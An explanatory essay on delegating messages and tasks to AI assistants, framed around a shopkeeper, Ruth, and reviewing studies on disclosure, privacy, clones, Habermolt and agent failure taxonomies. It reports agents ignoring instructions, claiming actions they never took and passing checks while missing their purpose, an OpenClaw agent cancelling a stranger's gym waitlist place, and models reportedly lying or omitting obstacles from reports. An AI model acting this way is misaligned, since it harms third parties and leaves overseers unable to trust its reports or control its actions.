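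Researchers call the use of AI to speak for a person AI-mediated communication. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) repeats Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues' definition of it as communication between people in which an intelligent agent changes, adds to or writes messages for one of them. The term covers anything from a suggested phrase to an AI representative, which speaks to other people or agents on a person's behalf.

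### From drafting to standing in

Ruth keeps the most control when the assistant only drafts her messages. She reads each draft, corrects any mistakes and sends it herself, so a customer can fairly hold her to what it says. But she may not feel that she wrote it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites a study in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors.

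A system can also reword what a person says before the listener hears it. *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes ProxyMe, a virtual-reality prototype that transcribes a person's speech, has a language model edit or extend it, and plays the result in a copy of the person's voice. This takes about 11.6 seconds, and there are no results from users yet. The researchers plan to compare versions that repeat the speaker's point, improve it or reach the opposite conclusion. If a supplier heard the opposite conclusion in Ruth's voice, he would take it as her view, and she would find it hard to disclaim responsibility because she had switched the system on.

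Ruth approves a kind of routine reply once, such as answers about opening hours, and the assistant then sends each one without showing her. She delegates more when she lets it represent her in her absence, because people will ask questions she has never answered. If the local traders' association asked whether she supports closing the high street to cars on Saturdays, the assistant would have to work out her opinion as well as express it.

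### Why a fact can be fine in one message and wrong in another

Suppose a customer, Mrs Okafor, needs a photograph framed by Friday for her husband's funeral. Ruth can mention the funeral to Mrs Okafor's sister, who is collecting the frame. Ruth has to tell the glass supplier that the order is urgent, but he doesn't need to know about the funeral.

The theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It describes a flow of information by the type of information, the sender, the person it concerns, the recipient and the terms on which it is shared. The funeral is the same fact in both messages, but the recipient and the terms are different. Mrs Okafor mentioned the funeral so that Ruth would finish the frame in time, and the supplier can help with that without knowing about it. An assistant therefore has to judge each fact against each recipient, rather than sort Ruth's mailbox once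 into private and public facts. This is difficult if its memory carries facts from one task to another.

### Who accepts what when an AI agent shares it

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, tested whether people set different limits on what may be shared when an AI agent does the sharing. In August 2025, they randomly assigned 169 US adults to one of six conditions. Participants imagined being the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about, and either the sender shared the information or the sender's AI agent did so automatically.

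Each participant saw ten of 60 scenarios and accepted or rejected nine versions of a message for each. The versions combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about a domestic violence survivor's new routine. The least revealing version was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing named her as Emily and said that she jogged at the park each morning, had been to a meeting at a named organisation and had completed her first therapy session.

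The researchers tested 14 hypotheses, separately for senders' own information and for other people's.

| Hypothesis about acceptance | Sender's own information | Someone else's information |
|---|---|---|
| More detail lowers it | Held | Held |
| More identifying information lowers it | Held | Held |
| The effect of detail depends on how identifying the message is | Did not hold | Held |
| A person's role changes it overall | Did not hold | Did not hold |
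| Role changes the effect of detail | Held | Did not hold |
| Role changes the effect of identifying information | Did not hold | Held |
| Delegation to AI lowers it overall | Did not hold | Did not hold |
| Delegation changes the effect of detail | Did not hold | Did not hold |
| Delegation changes the effect of identifying information | Held | Held |
| A high need for privacy lowers it overall | Did not hold | Did not hold |
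| Need for privacy changes the effect of detail | Did not hold | Did not hold |
| Need for privacy changes the effect of identifying information | Held | Held |
| Attitudes to AI change the effect of delegation | Did not hold | Did not hold |
| Older people accept less | Did not hold | Did not hold |

Recipients were less willing to accept names and other identifiers when an AI agent sent the message, but they did not reject agents' messages in general. In an exploratory analysis, they accepted fully identifying messages about the sender 28 to 30 percentage points less often when an agent sent them, and fully identifying messages about someone else 13 to 15 points less often. They accepted detailed messages about someone else 14 to 16 points more often from an agent if the messages identified nobody.

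The study doesn't rule out a general drop in acceptance. For senders' own information, estimated acceptance was lower, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Every scenario also broke an ordinary privacy norm, so the results apply more to passing on a friend's troubles than to confirming an order.

People often disagreed. Two people who judged the same scenario in the same condition gave matching answers on 59% of the versions, compared with 50% by chance. One person's answers to two different scenarios matched 64% of the time. Ruth's approval of one message is therefore a poor guide to what she would approve in another setting, and an even poorer guide to what Mrs Okafor would accept. Guo and colleagues argue that the agent's user should not be the only authority when the information belongs to someone else. Ruth can easily act on this by having the assistant leave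 out names and reasons, since the supplier only needs to know "I have an urgent order for Friday".

### Clones

Sounding like Ruth to people who know her is harder than leaving out a name. For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) held 38 interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about AI systems that imitate a person online. They showed people designs such as a clone that comments on friends' posts and one that turns down invitations. Six participants each supplied 100 of their own messages, which the researchers used to build a GPT-4 chatbot to imitate each one. Three friends of each participant then talked to the clone for five minutes.

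People liked the idea of using an AI clone to save effort in their friendships, but several disliked the thought of a friend doing the same to them. Some also worried that a clone would speak in the wrong manner, for example by talking to a new colleague as it would to a childhood friend.

One friend asked a clone for the worst film it had watched, and it named *The Room*, a popular answer online. The friend knew the real person had never seen it. A stranger would have had no reason to doubt the answer, and participants expected a clone to shape their impression of a person most when they didn't know that person. Most of Ruth's new customers would be in that position.

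The people represented by clones all expected to take responsibility when a clone misbehaved and to put things right with the other person directly. The friends, though, said they would usually let small faults pass and raise only serious ones with people they were close to. So Ruth can't treat a lack of complaints as a sign that the assistant's replies are good, because a customer who finds a reply odd may try another framer without complaining.

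These reactions came from people aged 19 to 34, were mostly to imagined uses, and involved chatbots from 2024. Newer models can probably imitate people better, which would make the tone less odd but invented facts harder to spot.

### Why a representative shouldn't impersonate its principal

Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, propose a "twin agent" that would tell colleagues what an absent person knows and thinks, and reflect how that person reasons. But it should never impersonate the person or commit to actions for them.

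Suppose such an agent tells Dan, who works in the shop on Saturdays, that Ruth would rather lose a sale than use plastic glazing, and this surprises him. The agent may have an incomplete picture of Ruth, Dan may not know her views as well as he thought, or the language model may have made the statement up. He can't tell which from the message. He could check a notice period against the contract, but to check what Ruth thinks he would have to ask her. Andersson and Elmqvist conclude that colleagues can't learn when a twin agent is likely to be wrong.

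That seems too strong, since Dan can ask Ruth on Monday, and after twenty such questions he would have a fair idea of the agent's weak points. Andersson and Elmqvist want colleagues to have easy ways to raise doubts with the real person. But Dan will check only if he knows he has been talking to an agent. The best argument against impersonation, which gets stronger as the imitation improves, is that he would take an invented opinion as Ruth's and have no reason to mention it to her.

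Dan couldn't judge from a label alone how much to believe. Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that the agent distinguish what the person wrote from what it has inferred, and name its source. Dan could then look up a statement like "Ruth wrote on 3 March that she won't use plastic on watercolours", and he would know to ask about one like "She would probably say the same about prints". The proposal comes from design discussions about a system still under construction, and nobody has tested whether people would make good use of the distinction.

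The ban on commitments is harder to defend in full. People have long let human agents sign for them within limits, and Ruth has authorised her assistant to buy a mount cutter. It would be enough to require that the assistant commit her only where she has authorised it to, and never just because it predicts she would agree.

### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents take part in group discussions for people who aren't there. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and what happened when people used it. Like the earlier Habermas Machine, Habermolt aims to produce one statement that a group can share. The Habermas Machine required people to write their own opinions and comment on drafts. On Habermolt, an agent can write the opinion, and users who disagree edit what their agent has produced instead of commenting on drafts.

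The agent collects its user's views mainly through interviews and decides what to keep in a plain text memory, which it uses in every discussion. For each topic, it turns this memory into a short opinion. The user can ask to be interviewed on the topic first or leave the agent to work alone. An agent working alone runs at intervals the user has set, looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user's views. Users may never hear of most of the discussions their agents join.

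The agents can read everyone's opinions but don't converse. Each can propose a statement for the group if an important position seems to be missing. Every agent then ranks all the statements, and the site picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats all the others head to head wins, and the rule can also settle cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents next review their choices.

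Users can read and change the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement the agent proposed. They can edit an opinion themselves, tell the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. The site then recalculates the result. Because people may not know what their agents have been doing, the site also sends a weekly email. A language model estimates which unreviewed action is most likely to misrepresent the user, and the email lists that action first, with a link to correct it.

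By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means they had the same content.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on the site's own system | 0.745 | 766 |
| From memory, on the user's own agent | 0.747 | 107 |
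| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", though nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. This suggests that agents were giving the language model's own view of a subject in place of the user's, much as models supplied their own prices for hotel rooms.

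The evidence for this is indirect. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who ask for one may already have more unusual views. Similar opinions could also be accurate if the users really agreed. The researchers could have settled this by asking users to write their own opinions before seeing their agents' versions, as in the held-out test.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing the group's statement, using ten discussions. Two language models judged, without input from users, how well each statement represented the participants and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's own method did best on representation, but its statements were vague, and the judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practicality. Statements produced by a single request to a model to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9 for practicality, but the judges disagreed sharply about how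 well they represented people. One judge rated them above a plain summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other did so in 87%.

Of 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted opinions, only 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions, or may never have checked them. A correction changed the agent's memory and therefore its future opinions, but didn't fix similar mistakes in past discussions. The site also couldn't distinguish users who were correcting an agent's mistake from those who had changed their minds.

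### Reaching the outcome the person would have reached

Low and colleagues describe *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) as the closest earlier work. That paper proposes a formal test of whether a representative leads the group to the same outcome it would have reached with the principal there.

Let π\* be the way the group would behave if everyone took part in person, and π̃ the way it behaves when agents stand in for some of them. The procedure τ turns behaviour into an outcome ω, and Q(ω) records what that outcome is worth to each participant. The standard measures

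gap = max over τ and Q of L(E<sub>π\*</sub>[Q(ω)], E<sub>π̃</sub>[Q(ω)])

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, and L measures the difference between the two averages. The maximum is the largest gap over all the procedures and valuations considered, and a smaller gap means better representation.

Suppose closing the street one Saturday a month is worth 8 to Ruth, and no change is worth 5. If she went to the traders' meeting herself, there would be a 60% chance of the monthly closure and a 40% chance of no change, so her average would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. An agent that says things she would never say, but leaves those chances the same, does equally well for her. An agent that argues her case badly and cuts the chance of a monthly closure to 30% leaves her with an average of 5.9, which is 0.9 lower than if she had gone herself.

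Jarrett and colleagues prefer this to asking whether the agent copies the person exactly. That standard is too strict, because some differences in wording don't affect the result. But checking each reply separately can miss small errors that add up over a long exchange.

The researchers tested the idea on 1,662 discussions among people in the UK. In each, three to five people wrote opinions on a political question, commented on an AI mediator's draft statement and received a revised version. The researchers trained models on some of the discussions, then used the models to write participants' comments in the others. When trained models replaced one person's comments or everyone's, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Untrained models did clearly worse.

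The people still wrote the opinions, and another model predicted their agreement, so the researchers accept that the result needs checking with real people. They also say they built the agents for simulation, not to replace people accountable for decisions. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) lists the paper as a 2023 workshop contribution, so the models are old.

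An agent can also pass an outcome test because its principal had no effect on the outcome. When the researchers replaced one person's comments, a judging model found the final statements about equally similar whichever model had written the replacement comments, apparently because the mediator tends to disregard outliers. If the traders would have voted for no change whatever Ruth said, an agent could wrongly tell all her neighbours that she wants the street closed without changing the outcome. Ruth would still mind, because she has to work next to them. Considering every possible procedure would catch some of these errors, but the experiment used only one.

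A harder problem arises when a discussion would change someone's mind. Suppose Ruth opposes a weekly closure because customers collect large frames by car. If she had been at the meeting, the baker would have told her that cars could still come in until ten, and she would have voted for the closure. An agent that follows her stated view votes against it and fails the test. An agent that correctly predicts her change of mind votes in favour and passes, even though Ruth told it she was opposed and has never heard the baker's argument.

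The formula can describe a person who responds to arguments, because π\* covers what people would do at each point in the discussion. But it uses fixed preferences to value outcomes. If Ruth values the closure at 3 before the meeting and would value it at 7 afterwards, the formula doesn't specify which number to use. It also can't show that the agent predicted her response correctly, since the conversation that would have changed her mind never happened.

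Ruth would lose something even if the prediction were right. If she had gone, she might have persuaded the baker to ask for a loading bay, and she would have understood why her neighbours wanted the closure. Low and colleagues note that deliberation is supposed to change people as well as count their views, but leave open whether it can still change them when agents deliberate on their behalf. A user might reconsider after reading the winning statement, but nobody could tell from the site whether the statement was the cause.

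For the traders' vote, the assistant should state the view Ruth gave it, say that she hasn't heard the discussion, and bring the baker's argument back to her before the vote closes. If the vote can't wait, the assistant should abstain unless she has told it how to vote.

### What disclosure does to trust

The neighbours would then know that they were dealing with an AI system, which may lower their trust in Ruth. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that disclosing AI use reduces trust in the person who used it, because others see that person's conduct as less legitimate. Trust fell however the disclosure was worded, whether it was voluntary or compulsory, and even when people had been told about the AI use beforehand. The evidence comes from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire,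 research shows*. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that the loss was smaller among people who already liked AI.

Readers may think less of the sender even when their opinion of the text doesn't change. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which an AI label didn't change trust in the quality of the writing but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working.

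The risk to the sender's reputation also depends on the message's purpose. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) had people read a message from a fictional friend, John, with or without a note that AI had helped write parts of it. In the larger of two experiments, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
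|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made him seem significantly less warm when he gave thanks or apologized, but made no significant difference when he boasted or blamed. The researchers attribute this to people treating an assisted message as weaker evidence of character, whether good or bad. In the smaller experiment, they asked participants how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write such a message, and divided the first answer by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the message is not evidence of warmth or coldness. An apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. Blame moved from 0.39 to 0.50, but that change alone wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence that labels soften unkind messages is weaker.

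John's label also made him seem less competent across all four kinds of message. The most common explanation people gave for his using AI was that he needed help finding the words. Few thought it was because he didn't care. This suggests that labeling a reply about opening hours should do little harm to Ruth's reputation for kindness, but labeling an apology removes much of the reason for sending it.

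Experiments on how much to disclose have had conflicting results. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that detailed notes about AI use lowered 40 readers' trust in news stories, while one-line notes didn't. Both kinds of note made readers check sources more. But in a crowdfunding experiment, *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that more explicit disclosure led to more favourable judgements, partly because people were less likely to suspect the creators of misrepresenting their use of AI. Forty readers are too few to show that a short note doesn't reduce trust, and Schilke and Reimann's larger body of evidence suggests that Ruth should expect to lose some.

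### The case for disclosing anyway

In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann also report finding that being exposed later damages trust more than disclosing at the start. This gives Ruth a selfish reason to disclose, but only when exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure loses her 1 unit of goodwill and exposure would lose her 4. She does better by disclosing if the chance of exposure is above 1/4. If each message has a 2% chance of exposing her, a single reply to a stranger is far below that threshold. But the glass supplier gets about 40 messages a year, and the chance that at least one exposes her is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 55%, so she should tell him once, at the start.

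Self-interest therefore doesn't justify telling a stranger that an AI is involved, so the argument has to rest on what the stranger is owed. People in the experiment by Guo and colleagues accepted different messages depending on whether an AI agent was sending them, and nobody can apply such a boundary without knowing that an agent is involved. Recipients also need to know this to judge an apology correctly, or to ask Ruth herself about a surprising answer. If customers value an apology less when it is labeled as AI-written, hiding the label earns Ruth goodwill for effort she didn't make. She can avoid having to choose whether to label the apology by writing it herself.

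It isn't clear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI writing becomes normal. In the meantime, a line such as "Ruth's AI assistant sent this. Reply RUTH to reach her" lets recipients know who wrote the message and easily report a fault they might otherwise ignore.

### Choosing which messages to send unseen

Ruth can have the assistant run the same checks on every outgoing message. It holds a message if any check fails or if it can't tell whether a check passes, and it never sends a held message just because she hasn't replied.

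1. Could the recipient hold Ruth to anything in it? A price, a promise or an admission of fault needs her approval, unless she has already authorised that exact commitment, such as a ten-day turnaround.

2. Does it reveal anything about Ruth or anyone else that this recipient doesn't already know? The assistant should remove names and reasons first. It holds the message if what remains would still tell the recipient something that Ruth, or the person concerned, might want to keep back.

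3. Will the recipient read it as a sign of what Ruth thinks or feels? Thanks, apologies and condolences should come from her, even if she asks for a draft.

4. Has the assistant handled enough messages of this kind correctly? Ruth has to have checked those messages herself, because recipients may not mention errors.

5. Does it say that an AI assistant sent it, and how to reach Ruth?

She should still read a random sample each month. Five messages that arrive on the same morning show how the checks work.

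| Incoming message | What decides it | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks whether the shop opens on bank holiday Monday. | The hours are public, and Ruth has checked 80 such replies without finding an error. | Sends the answer unseen, with the AI notice. |
| A man asks whether his wife's picture is ready. | She placed the order, and it could be a present for him. | Holds the reply. |
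| The glass supplier asks whether Ruth has been getting other quotes. | The truth weakens her bargaining position, and she has forbidden lies. | Holds the reply and shows her the question. |
| A customer complains that the shop scratched her wedding photograph. | She will want to know that Ruth is sorry, and an admission of fault could cost money. | Collects the order details for Ruth, who writes the reply. |
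| A paper supplier offers 4% off for a one-year commitment, if she accepts by five o'clock. | Accepting would bind her for a year. | Alerts her, and lets the offer lapse if she doesn't answer. |

Ruth could write a fixed reply for anyone who asks about somebody else's order: "Please ask the person who placed the order to contact us." The assistant could then safely answer the second message without her seeing it first. It would send the same words whether or not an order existed, so the man would learn nothing about his present.

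## Noticing failures, and withdrawing or restoring authority

Some failures will get past every check. Suppose Ruth looks at the workshop calendar on Wednesday and finds that Mrs Okafor's frame, due on Thursday in time for the funeral, is now scheduled for Monday. The assistant has given the Thursday slot to a Mr Hale, who wrote to ask for his frame sooner. Ruth can quickly move the job back, but what she should change afterwards depends on why the assistant moved it.

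### Three faults

The assistant may have misread Ruth, Ruth may have misread the assistant, or the assistant may have understood her wishes but done more than she allowed. The calendar looks the same in all three cases. Ruth needs the assistant's stored notes, her own instructions and the log of the assistant's actions to tell them apart.

| Fault | What Ruth might find | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
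| The system misread the person | A note that "rush orders go first", which she had said about one week in December | Correct the note and add its context |
| The person misread the system | She told it to "sort out dates with customers", thinking it could read the calendar but not change it | Check what it can change, and reword the instruction |
| The system exceeded its authorised scope | Her rule against moving booked jobs without asking was in its instructions, and it moved one anyway | Take away its ability to move jobs |

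Ruth can test her diagnosis on a copy of the calendar filled with invented customers. If she corrects the note and the assistant stops moving booked jobs, the note was probably the cause. If it still moves them despite having her rule, rewording the rule is unlikely to be enough. She should run the test several times.

Some failures don't come from a misunderstanding. If Ruth accepted a 5% error rate on magazine renewals and one goes wrong, she and the assistant may have understood each other correctly, and she needn't change anything.

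### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of such failures, drawn from 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It covers cases where an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect, and leaves out tasks that were too hard for the agent.

The researchers first drew up categories from 120 posts that described failures. They then used a language model to search increasingly large samples of the posts for kinds of failure they had missed, which added six categories. The finished taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. When the researchers used the model to apply it to the whole collection, they found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

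| Group | Share of reported failures | Most common failure in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%) |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Acting on work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Expressing too much certainty (3.6%) |
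| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The group has only this category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passing a check while missing its purpose |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Most of the posts came from programmers, and people tend to post about what annoyed them. The model's labels were usually right, but the model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample.

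The categories also describe what an agent did, not why. An agent might break Ruth's rule about booked jobs because it no longer had the rule in memory, or it might break the rule while still having it. She could use the taxonomy as a checklist of failures, but she would still have to work out the cause.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of reports, while termination and resource failures rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks, where the agents could waste more time. That's plausible, but the share of adherence failures could also have fallen only because people complained more about other problems.

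### Failures that people miss

The same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. When asked to recall a time an agent had failed them, only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read scenarios for five categories. With these reminders, participants together reported having experienced all 23. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it beforehand.

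How often a failure appeared on Reddit was also unrelated to how many people in the survey had experienced it. So if Ruth asks herself at the end of the month whether anything went wrong, she will probably miss a lot. She would do better to check a sample of the log against a list of possible failures.

Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the categories. They rated bypassing security controls as the most severe, at 4.24 out of 5. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested whether people would catch the failures. People may also judge a failure more serious because it is hard to notice.

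People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't, and said they would be more willing to delegate afterwards. They may have learned how to deal with it. But the survey covered people who use agents often, so it probably missed anyone who gave up after a bad failure.

Ruth also can't rely on the assistant to tell her what it did, since in one of every ten reported failures an agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. She should check the calendar, the sent folder and the bank statement rather than the assistant's summary of them. Mittal and colleagues want agent software to provide such evidence itself, such as screenshots or short replays.

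### Regret without a mistake

People can also be unhappy with an agent that did the job well. *Assistant or Actor?* defines delegation regret as regret that an agent acted beyond what its user would have authorised, rather than regret over an error the agent made. In the study, 20 computer science students, most with little experience of agents, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They worked through five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task from 1 to 5.

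| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out because all 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as its riskiest aspect, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. High stakes alone don't explain this reaction. Submitting the wrong assignment could also hurt a student's grade, but the agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before handing it in.

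The study can't show which feature of the email task lowered trust. The email was the only task in which the agent contacted someone else, and the only one in which it did something the student couldn't undo. It also had the lowest score for success, so weaker output may account for some of the drop in trust.

"Unauthorised" needs care here too, because the task was to draft and send the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for review. By the three-fault test, the agent stayed within the instruction, and the students misread the system by expecting a pause that the instruction didn't require. Arguably the agent also misread the students, because a good assistant would have guessed that they wanted to see the email first. Either way, Ruth can avoid the problem by writing "show me before you send it".

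The scheduling task gives a clearer example of an agent doing more than its user asked. Eight students liked the schedule but were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file in their folder without telling them.

### The gym booking

In August 2026, an Australian man whom the press called Andrew described a much worse case. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he had asked his OpenClaw agent to book his morning gym classes because he found booking them a chore. The agent found a way around the gym's limit on how far ahead members could book. Reports differ on whether it booked classes beyond that limit or only offered to.

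Andrew then asked the agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class, where he was fourth. The booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent removed the person in first place. It told him, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and reported that he was now third. He asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, connected the case with specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. On that view, the agent took Andrew's question too literally. That explains part of what happened, since "can you move me up?" could be a request for information or an instruction to try.

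But a better understanding of Andrew wouldn't have made the cancellation acceptable, because the place on the list belonged to a stranger and Andrew had no right to give it away. The agent's own message described the flaw as a missing check on cancelling other people's reservations, so it had information that the reservation wasn't Andrew's. Its main fault was therefore exceeding its authorised scope.

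When the agent got round the limit on advance booking, Andrew had some warning that it might treat a rule as optional if the software didn't enforce it. He then gave it another task on the same system with the same access. Most people would probably have missed the warning, because booking a class further ahead sounds like good service.

ASD advises people to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions, particularly those that affect other people. Reviewing the agent's actions would have helped Andrew more than restricting its tasks, since a gym booking already looks low-risk. The danger came from what the agent could access. Ruth should therefore consider what the assistant could do to other people with each connection she gives it, as well as how much the task matters to her.

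The evidence for this well-known case is thin. All the reports rest on one ABC News story, and Information Age notes that Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers doubt him. It is unclear which model the agent was using. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the magazine that the latest models from leading companies would usually refuse to do something like this.

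### Apologies, explanations and better behaviour

According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent apologised, wrote that it "should have been more careful" and promised not to touch anyone else's place. Andrew could reasonably wonder how much weight to give these statements.

Researchers first studied trust repair between people. In 2006, Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow published an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to a partner who had let them down. Consistent good behaviour restored their trust, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the partner had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same good behaviour.

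In 2023, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested ways for a robot co-worker to repair trust after repeated mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst. None fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

Neither experiment used a language-model agent, and both measured whether trust came back, not whether it should have. A person who apologises usually risks some embarrassment and may remember it next time. A language model can produce an apology without risking embarrassment. One user in the collection by Mittal and colleagues described an agent that got stuck in a loop and apologised 64 times. If an apology restores Ruth's trust while the cause of the failure remains, she is worse off than if the assistant had said nothing.

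A promise such as "I won't move booked jobs again" is useful only if it changes what the assistant does later. The assistant may not retain it after the conversation ends, so Ruth can start a new conversation, look for the rule in the stored notes, and run the calendar test again. If the assistant's explanation is that its calendar connection allows editing, she can check that in the settings.

Better behaviour is the strongest evidence for restoring authority, but only if it comes from situations like the one that went wrong, in which two customers wanted the same Thursday.

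Mittal and colleagues also asked participants what they would do after each failure. The most common longer-term response was to change the instructions, at 36%. People more often chose to change permissions after an agent had overstepped its authority, and to check its work themselves after it had misreported something. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions than those who had experienced one, which the researchers attributed to experienced users being more practical. Changing an instruction is quicker, but if the assistant broke a rule that was already in its instructions, repeating the rule is the weakest repair. The survey didn't measure which repairs worked.

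### When the model changes

Ruth may do all this and then find that the provider has replaced the model. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate version of a system can make the person and the system do worse together. People learn where the old version makes mistakes and check those places. If the new version makes mistakes elsewhere, they aren't looking. The researchers proposed measuring an update's compatibility:

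compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose Ruth has 100 contracts, and the old version reads the notice date correctly in the 80 that count in calendar days but wrongly in the 20 that count in working days. She knows this, so she reads those 20 herself and no errors get through. The new version gets 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20 right. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the new version is right on only 72 of the 80 contracts the old version got right, a compatibility of 90%. If Ruth keeps checking only the same 20 contracts, eight wrong dates get through.

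Recent models have changed in ways that would matter to her. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. In a deliberately difficult test of whether a model avoids overwriting users' data, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for the largest version. Anyone who looked only at the score for finishing the task correctly without overwriting anything would have missed this drop, because that score stayed at 0.44.

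OpenAI then said that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In September 2026 it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model reportedly acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

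A company ran these tests on its own models, not on the product Ruth bought, but they show why she can't assume a newer model is better in every way that matters to her. If a newer model followed her limits just as well but reported fewer obstacles, she would learn less from her monthly reading of the log.

After an update, she should repeat the tests in roughly this order:

1. Check its limits, with payments and sending switched off. Does it still ask about the £510 invoice, refuse the invented supplier's instruction and leave booked jobs where they are?

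2. Rerun the kinds of work she no longer checks. New errors there would do the most harm before she noticed them.

3. Compare its reports with the record. She can give it a contract with a missing page and see whether it mentions the gap.

4. Try the cases the old version got wrong. If the new one handles them, she may eventually be able to stop checking them.

5. Repeat the held-out test of her own choices if the assistant makes decisions that depend on her taste.

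She can reuse old cases for this, with the answers hidden from the assistant. Running the same cases on both versions makes a small test more informative, because only the results that change matter. If five results change, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, the chance that all five get worse is (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%.

Providers may not announce every change. Ruth could keep ten of her most revealing cases and run them on the first of each month.

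### After a failure

Back on Wednesday evening, Ruth still has a funeral order in the wrong place. She should deal with it in this order.

1. Stop the assistant. She should disconnect it from the calendar and the mailbox, since a message telling it to stop might not reach a task already in progress. She keeps a copy of the log and the calendar as they are, because she'll need both later. If the failure involved money, she would freeze the card as well.

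2. Undo what she can, by hand. She moves Mrs Okafor's job back to Thursday. Andrew asked his agent to reverse its own action, but if it had succeeded, it would probably have done so by making another unauthorised change to the gym's records. He would have done better to ring the gym.

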